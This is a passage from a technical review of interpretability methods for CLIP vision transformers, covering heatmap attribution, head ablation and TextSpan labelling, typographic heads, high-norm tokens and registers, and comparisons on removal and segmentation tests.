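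The decomposition can also get the direction of a patch's effect wrong. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two patches with values of 0.2 and 0.6. Their shares are 0.1 and 0.3, and the score is 0.4. Without the first patch, all the attention would go to the second and the score would rise to 0.6. The first patch therefore has a positive share even though its presence lowers the score. Attention relevance has the same problem, since both products are positive and clipping leaves them unchanged.

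Across several layers, attention relevance has one advantage for this question because its gradients include indirect effects that the decomposition leaves out. Whether this advantage outweighs the double counting that occurs when the method chains layers depends on the model and can't be determined from the algebra.

Subtracting an average heatmap shows what raised the score for one text more than for others. Gandelsman and colleagues do this for their segmentation maps, using the average over all ImageNet class descriptions, and describe it as removing bias terms. Because the decomposition is linear in the text embedding, the resulting map shows how each region contributes to the difference between the class's score and the average score. If the class's map had 0.10 at the dog and 0.14 at the grass, and the average map had 0.02 and 0.12, the subtraction would leave 0.08 and 0.02, and the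 dog would rank first.

Subtracting one finished relevance map from another does not work in the same way, because clipping has already removed the negative values from each. One would have to take the gradient of the difference between the scores and clip afterwards. This would also shrink the correction for the embedding's length, making it proportional to the difference between the scores instead of the score itself.

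## Which layers and heads carry the score

Attention relevance and embedding decomposition both build their maps from what attention heads write to the class token. ViT-L/14 has 384 heads in 24 layers, and they don't contribute equally. Gandelsman and colleagues used their decomposition to find the layers that matter most and wrote text descriptions of the heads in those layers.

### Ablating the direct effects of layers

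Their main tool was mean-ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a dataset, in this case ImageNet's validation set. They replaced only the component's term in the final sum, so later layers still received the original output and the experiment measured only direct effects. They tested three models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. The table gives zero-shot ImageNet accuracy in percent. "Class token" stands for the terms in which the class token attends to itself.

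| Model | Intact | MLPs ablated | Class token ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

Ablating every MLP at once lowered accuracy by between one and about three points. Gandelsman and colleagues then ablated the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, where it dropped drastically. In ViT-L/14, most of the direct effect therefore comes from the 64 heads in those layers, out of 384 in total. Towhee's default setting for attention relevance uses only the last layer of ViT-B/16, so it leaves out three of the last four layers.

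However, accuracy doesn't fully show how much a component contributes to the score. If an MLP adds the same vector to every image's representation, mean-ablation leaves that vector in place, even though it may make up a large part of each CLIP score. In their later paper on neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues describe the direct effects of the MLPs as close to constant. The MLPs' direct terms therefore do little to distinguish images, but they could still be a large share of any single score.

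Not all vision transformers share this concentration in late layers. Balasubramanian and colleagues ablated layers from last to first. The accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, soon fell to zero. The accuracy of models trained on ImageNet declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half their layers had been ablated. One of these models, MaxViT, lost very little accuracy when they ablated its last four layers. They conclude that ImageNet-trained models store useful features redundantly across layers.

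### What a small direct effect leaves out

A layer with almost no direct effect can still be essential, because later layers may depend on its output. For MLPs, this is partly due to how direct effect is defined. An MLP processes every token, but only its output for the class token enters the final sum. Its output for the 196 patch tokens of ViT-B/16 has a direct effect of exactly zero, even if later heads carry that information to the class token.

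A neuron's second-order effects, which act through later attention heads, are part of this indirect influence. In ViT-B/32, whose 12 layers are numbered 0 to 11, Gandelsman and colleagues found that ablating these effects reduced accuracy most for the MLPs in layers 8 to 10. Each MLP comes after the attention step in its own layer, so these three feed the attention steps of layers 9 to 11, which have the largest direct effects. Late MLPs evidently prepare much of the information that the last heads collect. In ViT-L/14, the largest drop was smaller and the effect was spread over more layers.

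These neurons can also be used to change CLIP's decisions. Many respond to several unrelated things. One, for example, writes in a direction that matches both "yacht" and "cabriolet". For each pair of classes, Gandelsman and colleagues chose the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 that best separated them and looked for other words that matched those neurons. They then used an image generator to add the corresponding objects to pictures of one class. Of 100 such pictures of dogs, CLIP classified an average of 22.7 as deer, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For the other four pairs of classes, CLIP misclassified between 5.3 and 8.0 pictures in 100.

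A late head that adds information about shape to the class token may only be passing on what an earlier MLP computed, so the label "shape" may not describe what the head itself computes.

### How TextSpan labels a head

TextSpan looks for descriptions that account for how a head's output varies between images. Let $c_1,\dots,c_K$ be the outputs of one head for $K$ images, summed over tokens and projected into the shared image-text space, and let $c_{\text{avg}}$ be their mean. The aim is to find a set $\mathcal T$ of $m$ descriptions that maximizes the explained variance

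$$V(\mathcal T)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}(c_k-c_{\text{avg}})\big\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the text embeddings. This resembles principal component analysis, except that every direction has to come from a text. There is no formula for the best set, so the algorithm builds one greedily:

1. Collect the head's outputs for many images.
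2. Encode a pool of candidate descriptions with CLIP's text encoder, and project each embedding onto the space that the head's outputs span.
3. Take the dot product of every description with every output, and compute the variance of each description's values across images.
4. Select the description with the highest variance.
5. Subtract from every output, and from every description, its component along the selected direction.
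6. Return to step 3 until there are $m$ descriptions.

Gandelsman and colleagues used a pool of 3,498 sentences, which they generated by asking ChatGPT for general characteristics of images.

Step 5 stops the algorithm from choosing near-synonyms. Suppose a head's outputs for four images are $(3,1)$, $(3,-1)$, $(-3,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$, and the pool contains "red" at $(1,0)$, "pink" at $(0.8,0.6)$ and "striped" at $(0,1)$. The variances are 9 for "red", 6.12 for "pink" and 1 for "striped", so TextSpan selects "red". Subtracting the first coordinate leaves "pink" at $(0,0.6)$ with a variance of 0.36, while "striped" still has 1, so TextSpan selects "striped" second instead of "pink".

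A high variance shows that the head's output varies between images along a direction, but not which way along it the output tends to point. The head in this example writes towards "red" for two images and away from it for the other two. If it wrote towards "dog" by the same amount for every image, "dog" would have zero variance and TextSpan would never select it.

To test the descriptions, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the output of each head in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 with its projection onto the head's selected texts, and mean-ablated everything else. With 60 descriptions per head, accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model.

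This result is less impressive than it looks because each head in ViT-L/14 can write in only about 64 directions, so 60 directions of almost any kind would cover most of that space. Better evidence for the descriptions is their accuracy, which was higher than that of common English words or random vectors at every set size tested, from 10 to 60. A larger pool of 28,767 sentences about the ImageNet classes reached high accuracy with fewer descriptions per head, but had little advantage at 60.

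### Heads with and without a clear role

The first few descriptions often share a theme. The table shows examples from ViT-L/14, with layers and heads numbered from zero, so layer 23 is the last.

| Head | Apparent role | Subjects of the first three descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shape | Semicircular arch; isosceles triangle; oval |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | Charcoal gray; sepia photograph; white backdrop |
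| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | Six subjects; four people; the number 3 |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Geolocation | Arizona desert; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro |
| Layer 21, head 6 | Unclear | Italian pizzerias; motorsport race; street fashion |
| Layer 20, head 12 | Unclear | Grainy old film; detailed illustration; beach sunset |

Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three reasons why some heads have no clear role. A head may not represent one coherent property, the pool may lack the right descriptions, or several heads may represent a property only together.

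The sentence pool can also make a head's role look clearer than it is. After generating the first sentences, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. A colour head can therefore easily return five colour descriptions, while a head for a property with only one sentence in the pool can return at most one that fits.

In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) measured how consistent each head's labels are. They took the first five TextSpan descriptions of each head in the last four layers, had ChatGPT name the common concept, and asked three language models whether each description matched it, counting a match only if all three agreed. In six CLIP models, they then disabled either the heads with five matches or those with at most one.

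Disabling the consistent heads usually did more damage than disabling the inconsistent ones. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, fell from 68.22% to 51.70% without the consistent heads and to 65.38% without the inconsistent ones. Disabling the same number of random heads also did less damage than disabling the consistent ones. In ViT-L/14, disabling the consistent heads lowered accuracy only from 78.28% to 75.66%, so larger models seem to depend less on a few specialized heads. There were exceptions, such as a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION data, where disabling the inconsistent heads did more damage on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes.

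Other researchers question whether a head should have a single label. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that one component often encodes several features and that representing one feature may take several components, so they score every component-feature pair instead. Bu and Gandelsman argue that CLIP has far more concepts than heads, so each head has to handle several. When they applied TextSpan to a head in a ResNet-based CLIP, the first three words were "slr", "vantage" and "jetta".

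*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) reports that a head's specialization lies in the principal components of its output, and that components computed on a broad dataset such as ImageNet also capture the head's behaviour on other datasets. A label for a single component may therefore be more accurate than a label for the whole head, and may also apply to images other than those used to find the component.

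### Labels read from the weights

Gentile and colleagues also label the 64 output directions that they compute from the weights of each head in ViT-L/14. They describe each direction as a sum, with non-negative coefficients, of a few concepts from ConceptNet, a large dictionary of everyday terms.

The algorithm adds one concept at a time, favouring concepts that account for what the previous ones left unexplained, with a bonus for those that resemble the concepts already chosen. Without the bonus, the descriptions reconstructed the directions well but mixed unrelated concepts. Taking only the most similar concepts gave coherent lists that captured a narrow part of each direction.

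For several heads, the published labels agree with TextSpan's. TextSpan's labels for head 7 of layer 22 describe scenes from winter, spring, autumn and summer, and the strongest direction in the head's weights matches "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". For head 4 of layer 20, TextSpan's labels describe the number of people in an image, and the strongest direction matches "two girls" and "two combatants". These are selected examples, but the agreement is reassuring because TextSpan uses a head's outputs on images, while the other method uses only its weights.

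The labels from weights are also more specific, since they separate winter from the other seasons. But they show only what the head can write, and the head may rarely use some of its strongest directions.

### Removing location heads on Waterbirds

If the TextSpan descriptions are right, removing heads that encode location should make CLIP less dependent on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset where the background often misleads the classifier. They read the descriptions, marked the heads that seemed to encode geolocation or the type of place, and mean-ablated those heads' direct effects. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. For comparison, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result.

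| Model | Intact | Location heads ablated | Best random ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

The 25.2-point gain on ViT-L/14 is strong evidence that the labels are informative, though ablating random heads gained ten points without using them. The ten random heads may have included some location heads, and picking the best of five trials biases the random result upward. The gain on ViT-H/14 was only 6.1 points, but the results for the separate groups, before and after ablation, suggest an explanation other than less useful labels.

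| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 96.1 → 94.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 94.8 → 94.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

In all three models, accuracy rose in both groups with a misleading background. On ViT-H/14, the accuracy gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land shrank from 32.6 points to 19.0, and the gap for landbirds shrank from 25.4 to 10.1, so the ablation reduced this model's reliance on the background. Accuracy in its worst group stayed low because the model recognizes waterbirds poorly even on water, which removing evidence about the background can't fix.

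Gentile and colleagues repeated the test on ViT-L/14 by removing single directions instead of whole heads. They found the directions without using any images, and used a language model to pick out those whose labels concerned the background. Removing these raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%, slightly above the 68.0% they got by setting the outputs of TextSpan's location heads to zero. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%.

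Someone still has to decide which of TextSpan's labels count as background, and Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) object in *Debiasing CLIP* that reading its output takes a lot of manual work and is often inconclusive. They instead use the model's mistakes to find the heads that encode background. For each image of a bird on a mismatched background, they find the head that contributes most to the difference between the two class scores. They then compare how often each head ranks first among the images the model got wrong and among those it got right. Heads that rank first more often among the mistakes are likely to encode the background. This method avoids reading labels, but it requires images whose classes and backgrounds are known or predicted.

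### Disabling heads inside the network

The Waterbirds experiment of Gandelsman and colleagues changes only the final sum. Disabling a head during the forward pass also removes its influence on later layers, so it better tests whether the model needs the head. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) disabled each of the 144 heads in a Chinese-language CLIP with a ViT-B encoder this way. They cut the head's attention to image tokens to a tenth and rescaled the weights to sum to one, so the class token received most of the attention.

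Some heads made the model worse at finding the image that matches a caption. Disabling the most harmful head raised mean recall from 79.9% to 81.1%. The five heads whose removal helped most were all in layers 9 to 11. Disabling every head that was harmful on its own raised mean recall to 82.5%, and recall also improved on images not used to choose the heads.

Whether a head is harmful depends on the task. On another benchmark, Lin and colleagues disabled a set of heads chosen for photographs with captions. The correct image then ranked first for 77.4% of captions on natural images, up from 74.8%, but for only 14.6% on non-natural images, down from 17.1%, so some of the disabled heads evidently help with non-natural images.

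Specialized heads also occur outside CLIP's encoder. *Head Pursuit* (2025) studied LLaVA, which passes image tokens to a language model, and found that intervening on a small set of the language model's heads significantly disrupted image classification. Datasets with related subjects tended to share specialized heads.

### Heads that read written text

CLIP responds to text in images, so it may classify a photograph of a cat as a goose if someone writes "Goose" across it. This may happen in head 8 of layer 22 in ViT-L/14, since each of the first five descriptions TextSpan gives for that head is of a photo with a particular letter.

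*Dyslexify* (2025) looked for heads that attend to text in images by adding text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measuring how strongly each head attended to that area. Most heads did not favor it, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The amount of information about the text in the model's internal state rose sharply only after the layers that contain these heads.

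A head can attend to text without passing on what the text looks like, so Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) also examined the heads' outputs in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They trained a network to split each head's output into many rarely active features, added text to the margins of unlabelled images, and measured how much each feature depended on the patches with text. Even a patch that receives attention supports a feature only if its value is above the head's attention-weighted average.

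They then moved all of the class token's attention in the selected heads from the patches to the class token itself. Averaged over five OpenCLIP models, accuracy on photographs of objects with misleading sticky notes rose from 45.6% to 75.8%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell only from 81.5% to 81.1%. Because the change happens during the forward pass, it tests both the direct and indirect effects of the heads. This is some of the clearest evidence that a small group of late heads can determine which content in an image decides its predicted class.

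The label "reads text" may be too strong. When Liu and colleagues replaced the words with scrambled characters, the ranking of the heads barely changed on ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.978) and stayed similar on ViT-H/14 (0.794). Their measure therefore finds heads that respond to the appearance of writing, whether or not it spells a word. On ViT-B/16, a blank border predicted which heads were worth disabling about as well as real words did, so some of that model's apparent text heads may simply respond to the edges of an image.

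## Where localization arises

The late heads that determine CLIP's classifications also produce most of the decomposition's heatmap. Whether this map shows where the evidence is in the image depends on what the patch tokens contain when those heads attend to them.

### From patch contributions to a heatmap

The decomposition's heatmap for a text $t$ has the value $E_i(t)=\langle c_{\text{patch}}^{i},\,e_t\rangle$ at patch $i$, where $c_{\text{patch}}^{i}$ is the sum of the patch's contributions over heads and layers. For segmentation, Gandelsman and colleagues subtract the average of the maps for all ImageNet class descriptions. With $K$ descriptions, this gives

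$$E_i(t)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}E_i(t_k)=\langle c_{\text{patch}}^{i},\,e_t-\bar e\rangle$$

where $\bar e$ is the mean of the $K$ text embeddings. Averaging a thousand maps therefore takes only one extra dot product per patch.

Apart from the scale and the terms that belong to no patch, the new map's values sum to the image's score for the text minus its average score over all classes. The map therefore depends on the reference prompts. If they were all dog breeds, $\bar e$ would contain much of what dogs have in common, and the map for "beagle" would show mainly what distinguishes a beagle from other dogs.

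With a single alternative, the subtraction maps the difference between two prompts, $\langle c_{\text{patch}}^{i},\,e_{t_1}-e_{t_2}\rangle$. In the examples Gandelsman and colleagues show, the regions that favour one text are those mentioned only in that text. A value near zero means that the patch supports both texts about equally, though it may still contribute a lot to each score.

### Maps for one head and one text direction

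Leaving out the sum over heads and layers gives a separate map for each head, $\langle c_{i,l,h},e_t\rangle$. Gandelsman and colleagues use these maps to check the TextSpan labels. For a given image and head, they draw maps for two of the head's 60 descriptions, the ones most and least similar to the head's output.

Head 13 of layer 22 in ViT-L/14 is one of the geolocation heads. For a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the description most similar to the head's output is "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contribute to that description's direction are those on the tower. In another example, the patches with triangles contribute most to a direction labelled "isosceles triangle".

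Choosing the most similar description guarantees that the head's total output matches the text, but the match could still come from an irrelevant part of the image. The agreement in position is therefore evidence for the labels, although the examples were selected. The Eiffel Tower example also shows that a location head can rely on a foreground object, so "location" in these labels does not always mean background.

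### Evidence on depth

The decomposition's map includes every layer, but the last four attention layers account for most of the direct effect on accuracy. Earlier layers could still affect the map. The ablation behind this finding replaced each early layer's total output with its average over images, and did not measure how that total divides among the patches. Positive and negative patch terms could cancel in the total and still leave a visible pattern on the map.

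Bousselham and colleagues compared layers using photographs from PascalVOC, a dataset with object masks. They computed LeGrad's map at each layer and averaged its values inside the mask of the named object, then rescaled the averages so that the strongest layer was one and the weakest zero. In most models the strongest layers were near the end.

The position of the peak varied between models with the same architecture and training loss. In ViT-L/14, the signal was strongest in the last layer for OpenAI's model and one trained on LAION-400M, but in the second-last layer for MetaCLIP. The LAION-400M model also had a stronger signal in its middle layers. The class "person" was an exception in every model, with more signal in the middle layers. Bousselham and colleagues suggest that people are so common in the training data that the network recognizes them early.

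This measure uses only values inside the mask, so a layer with large gradients over the whole image would score as high as one with large gradients only on the object. It shows which layers have a strong signal on the object, but that is related to localization rather than the same thing.

Bousselham and colleagues also varied the number of layers included in the map. In negative removal tests, ViT-B/16 did best with few layers, while ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 improved as more were included. In tests of locating named objects in OpenImagesV7, a large and varied photograph collection, all three models improved with additional layers until the results levelled off, and larger models needed more layers to reach that point. In a separate ablation on ViT-L/14, using every layer's own tokens instead of only the last layer's features raised the area for negative removal from 49.32 to 54.48. The gain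 on the larger ViT-H/14 was smaller, from 59.55 to 61.72.

Grad-ECLIP's results seem to suggest the opposite. Zhao and colleagues combined maps from different numbers of layers and removed pixels or words in the order the maps ranked them. The table shows the insertion area minus the deletion area when CLIP retrieved the MSCOCO image that matches a caption. Higher values are better.

| Layers combined, starting from the last | Image map | Word map |
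|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | −0.006 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| 4 | −0.044 | 0.025 |
| 8 | −0.183 | 0.030 |
| 10 | −0.141 | 0.028 |
| 12 | −0.147 | 0.013 |

The image map is best with one layer and worst with eight, while the word map is best with eight. Even a random ranking would score below zero in the image test, because the test stops at half the pixels, so deletion always leaves at least half the image and insertion never shows more than half. But the eight-layer image map scored much lower than rollout, which ignores the text and scored −0.065 in the same test. This suggests that the eight-layer map systematically ranks important regions low.

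### Why these findings need not conflict

Much of the disagreement over how many layers to include disappears when the comparison is limited to one model and one kind of test. Zhao and colleagues used ViT-B/16, and LeGrad also did best with few layers on that model in a removal test. The evidence for including many layers comes from larger models and localization tests. Extra layers may help a map cover the whole object without making it a better account of the score.

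The methods also measure different things. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of how researchers apply Grad-CAM to these models, notes that heatmaps of token activations and heatmaps of the class token's attention do not necessarily explain the same thing. The same caution applies when comparing the methods' results layer by layer. The decomposition measures what each layer adds to the final embedding, LeGrad measures how sensitive a layer's provisional score is to attention in that layer, and Grad-ECLIP multiplies a layer's values by gradients that include the effects of all later layers.

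Including an early layer therefore affects the two methods differently. In the decomposition, a layer with small contributions changes the map only slightly. Grad-ECLIP doesn't limit a layer's effect in this way, because its rescaled weights can be high for patches that received little attention from the class token.

On ViT-B/16, the decomposition shows that four layers matter, yet Grad-ECLIP's image map is already much worse with four layers than with one. Zhao and colleagues propose that noise in the lower layers causes the drop, but it may also come partly from Grad-ECLIP's approximations. Running the same removal test on the decomposition's map, one layer at a time, would help separate the two explanations.

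Dinh-Duc, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *LAS-CLIP*, provide another kind of evidence by changing the attention directly. They kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained a small add-on module that receives a mask of the target region and adjusts the attention scores of each head in the last one to four layers. They measured classification accuracy on ImageNet-S, using its object masks as input, and also tested the module on RefCOCO, where the model must pick out the object a phrase describes.

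| Layers adjusted | ImageNet-S, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-S, ViT-L/14 | RefCOCO validation, both models combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 73.5% | – |
| 1 | 70.7% | 78.1% | 54.9% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 77.7% | 55.8% |
| 3 | 69.9% | 77.6% | 57.5% |
| 4 | 69.6% | 76.6% | 57.3% |

Adjusting only the last layer gave the best classification accuracy, while adjusting three layers helped with phrases that single out one object. The decomposition's heatmaps also moved towards the target region when the mask was correct. The experiment shows that adjusting late attention is enough to redirect CLIP to a region, but early attention might also be enough, since Dinh-Duc and colleagues did not test early layers alone.

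### Does a patch token still represent its patch?

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) states that the output of attention is a weighted sum of local data only if the tokens contain purely local information. Drawing a token's contribution at the token's own square is correct only under this condition. The paper defines a token as local if the network computed it from a single patch, without influence from the others.

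In CLIP, only the input to the first attention layer meets this condition. The last four layers of ViT-B/16 read patch tokens that have passed through 8 to 11 attention steps, and those of ViT-L/14 read tokens that have passed through 20 to 23. *SAP-ViT* (2026) concludes that the position of an influential patch token does not necessarily identify the image region responsible for its contribution. It proposes a way to map such contributions back to the input, but describes the resulting association as approximate.

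Accumulating attention relevance over layers is meant to correct for mixing. In the two-layer example, it assigned to patch B the contribution that reached the class token through patch A. The decomposition would assign that contribution to A.

Local information can survive mixing because the residual stream carries each token's earlier content forward. The LAS-CLIP experiment suggests that much of it does. Adjusting the last layer can change only how the class token weights the patches and itself, yet accuracy on ViT-B/16 rose by 4.2 points when the module was given the squares that the object covered. The tokens at those squares must therefore still contain useful information about the object, even after 11 layers. They may also contain information from elsewhere, but the experiment does not show how much.

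### High-norm tokens in plain background

Some patch tokens lose almost all connection to their position. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that a small fraction of patch tokens have vectors about ten times as long as the rest. They studied these tokens mainly in DINOv2, where they made up about 2% of the total in the largest model, but also found them in the base and large OpenCLIP models. The long vectors tend to occur in patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as plain background.

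To find out what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to read information from a single DINOv2 token.

| Information read from one token | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Its position in the image | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| The pixels of its patch (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Image class, ImageNet | 65.8% correct | 69.0% correct |
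| Image class, aircraft models | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |

High-norm tokens retained less information about their own patch but more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues propose that the network learns to recognize redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store and process global information.

The token for a patch of empty sky can therefore hold evidence about a dog elsewhere in the photograph, and the decomposition would attribute that evidence to the sky patch. Attention relevance has the same problem, and the large attention weights these tokens receive can make it worse.

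Researchers disagree about what high-norm tokens store. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (2026) split these tokens into separate features and used a vision-language model to caption the patches where each feature was most active. The captions mostly described background structure and texture. The method could favour this result, because high-norm tokens occur in background patches whatever they store. But the study got a similar result after projecting DINOv2's activations into CLIP's space, which makes captioning bias less likely to be the whole explanation. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) applies a similar technique to CLIP itself to identify the features in these tokens that represent global information.

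Studies also define outlier tokens differently. Darcet and colleagues used a length above 150 for DINOv2, while *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the longest 2% in each model. Every model has outliers under the second definition, so their presence alone doesn't distinguish one model from another.

### Registers with and without retraining

Darcet and colleagues added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input. Registers correspond to no patch, and the model discards them at the end. Models trained with registers no longer had high-norm patch tokens. Their OpenCLIP model classified ImageNet about equally well with registers (60.1%) and without (59.9%). However, this solution requires retraining the model.

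Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, obtained a similar effect in existing models. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, they traced the high norms to the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on the affected patches. They could move the high norms to any chosen patch by copying each of these neurons' highest activation there and setting its activations everywhere else to zero. To clear the high norms from the image patches, they moved them to an extra token, initially all zeros.

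Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3% when another token held the high norms. Switching the neurons off without providing that token lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the high norms, but not in any particular patch. A bright background spot on a heatmap may therefore affect the score even though its position is not meaningful.

Jiang and colleagues also used the neurons to hide parts of an image. In photographs of objects with misleading words written on them, they moved the high norms onto the text. This lowered the share of images that OpenAI's CLIP misclassified as the written word from 50.5% to 7.5%, almost the same as when they painted over the text (7.6%). The result is direct evidence that, in CLIP, a patch's own content largely stops influencing the output once its token becomes an outlier.

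The extra token improved how well the class token's average attention in the last layer matched object masks as measured by mIoU, which rose from 34.7 to 40.0, but pixel accuracy fell slightly from 76.0 to 74.2. Jiang and colleagues did not test the decomposition or attention relevance. Their method had almost no effect on a technique that discovers objects from OpenCLIP's internal features, although it helped greatly when the technique was applied to DINOv2.

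A cleaner heatmap does not always explain more of the score. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that if the class token attends mainly to the registers, its attention to the patches may look less noisy but be uninformative. In the decomposition, a register's contribution would be part of the remainder that belongs to no patch. Reporting the size of that remainder beside the heatmap would show how much of the score the heatmap leaves out.

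### Separating a concept from its context

Even a contribution shown in the right place may come from something that only suggests the named object. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in classifiers that first use CLIP to score concepts such as "wings" or "beak" and then predict the class from those scores. The scores explain a classifier's decisions well only if a high score for "beak" means that a beak is visible.

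The experiment compared three groups of images: images of a class with a typical part visible, images of the same class without that part visible, and images of another class that lacks the part. The datasets covered monuments (MonumAI), birds (CUB) and everyday objects (ImageNet). The table shows average CLIP scores multiplied by 100. The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the images without the part scored higher.

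| Dataset | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The score depends strongly on the class and hardly at all on whether the part is visible. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the images without the part include more close-ups, and Kazmierczak and colleagues believe close-ups raise the score.

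Their method, CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability), starts from the decomposition's map for each head, $A_{l,h}$, and works as follows:

1. Replace each value with the median of the 3 by 3 block of patches around it. This removes isolated peaks, which they attribute to high-norm tokens. Call the filtered map $f(A_{l,h})$.
2. For images with known object masks, mark the patches where the filtered map is above its mean, and measure their intersection over union (IoU) with the mask of a concept.
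3. Give each head the weight $w_{l,h}=\mathbb E\big[1-e^{-a\,\mathrm{IoU}}\big]$, where $a$ is a constant that sets how quickly the weight rises with overlap.
4. Split the filtered map into an object part, $w_{l,h}\,f(A_{l,h})$, and a context part, $(1-w_{l,h})\,f(A_{l,h})$, and sum each over all heads and layers.

CHILI applies a head's weight equally to every patch, so it separates heads rather than regions. Suppose a head has a weight of 0.8 and contributes 0.3 from a bird and 0.1 from the water. Its object map then has 0.24 on the bird and 0.08 on the water, and its context map has 0.06 and 0.02, so the two maps have the same spatial pattern. The method works only to the extent that some heads consistently attend to objects and others to their surroundings. The median filter can also erase a real object that covers only a few patches.

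Kazmierczak and colleagues tested whether the sum of the object map separates images with a visible part from images of the same class without it. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random image with the part scores higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Score used | MonumAI | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLIP score | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
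| Isolated peaks only | 0.548 | 0.495 | 0.487 |
| Head correction of Yeo and colleagues | 0.555 | 0.566 | 0.532 |
| CHILI's object part | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |

CHILI did best on all three datasets, but its lead on CUB was negligible and even its best result was not far above chance. The isolated peaks were no better than the full score at detecting a visible part, which fits the view that they hold information about the image as a whole. CHILI's object map matched object masks better than the original decomposition did, though the gain was smaller for parts than for whole objects.

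The object map is faithful to a model that uses the object score. Better localization does not make it a more faithful explanation of the original CLIP score, which still includes the context that CHILI reduces. Kazmierczak and colleagues built classifiers that use the object score, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 74.67% to 74.34% on MonumAI, from 73.55% to 72.80% on ImageNet and from 65.05% to 64.90% on CUB. They acknowledge that the separation of object and context is incomplete, and that the method ignores indirect effects and assumes each head has a single role.

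## Comparison with Grad-CAM on removal and segmentation tests

In published removal tests on CLIP, attention relevance and the decomposition both rank image regions more faithfully than Grad-CAM, with the decomposition ahead by a wider margin. In segmentation tests, the decomposition also outperforms Grad-CAM on measures that need no threshold, but results for attention relevance are mixed. Nearly all the figures come from papers that propose a rival method, and some of the largest gaps are smaller than they first appear.

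### Removal tests on CLIP and SigLIP

Bousselham and colleagues ran positive and negative removal on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with four OpenCLIP models and SigLIP. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, in percent, for maps of the predicted class. Better maps have lower areas for positive removal and higher areas for negative removal. Raw attention, which does not depend on the text, is the class token's average attention in the last layer for CLIP and the pooling attention for SigLIP.

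| Model and test | Grad-CAM | Raw attention | Attention relevance | Decomposition | LeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, positive | 36.52 | 20.23 | 18.66 | 15.10 | 15.06 |
| ViT-B/16, negative | 32.01 | 46.97 | 47.91 | 50.92 | 50.24 |
| ViT-L/14, positive | 23.81 | 23.49 | 20.67 | 16.77 | 15.98 |
| ViT-L/14, negative | 45.24 | 47.14 | 49.69 | 53.17 | 53.11 |
| ViT-H/14, positive | 40.98 | 29.25 | 26.17 | 20.07 | 19.30 |
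| ViT-H/14, negative | 45.26 | 54.42 | 56.55 | 60.14 | 60.02 |
| ViT-bigG/14, positive | 57.53 | 31.25 | 29.21 | 21.96 | 21.33 |
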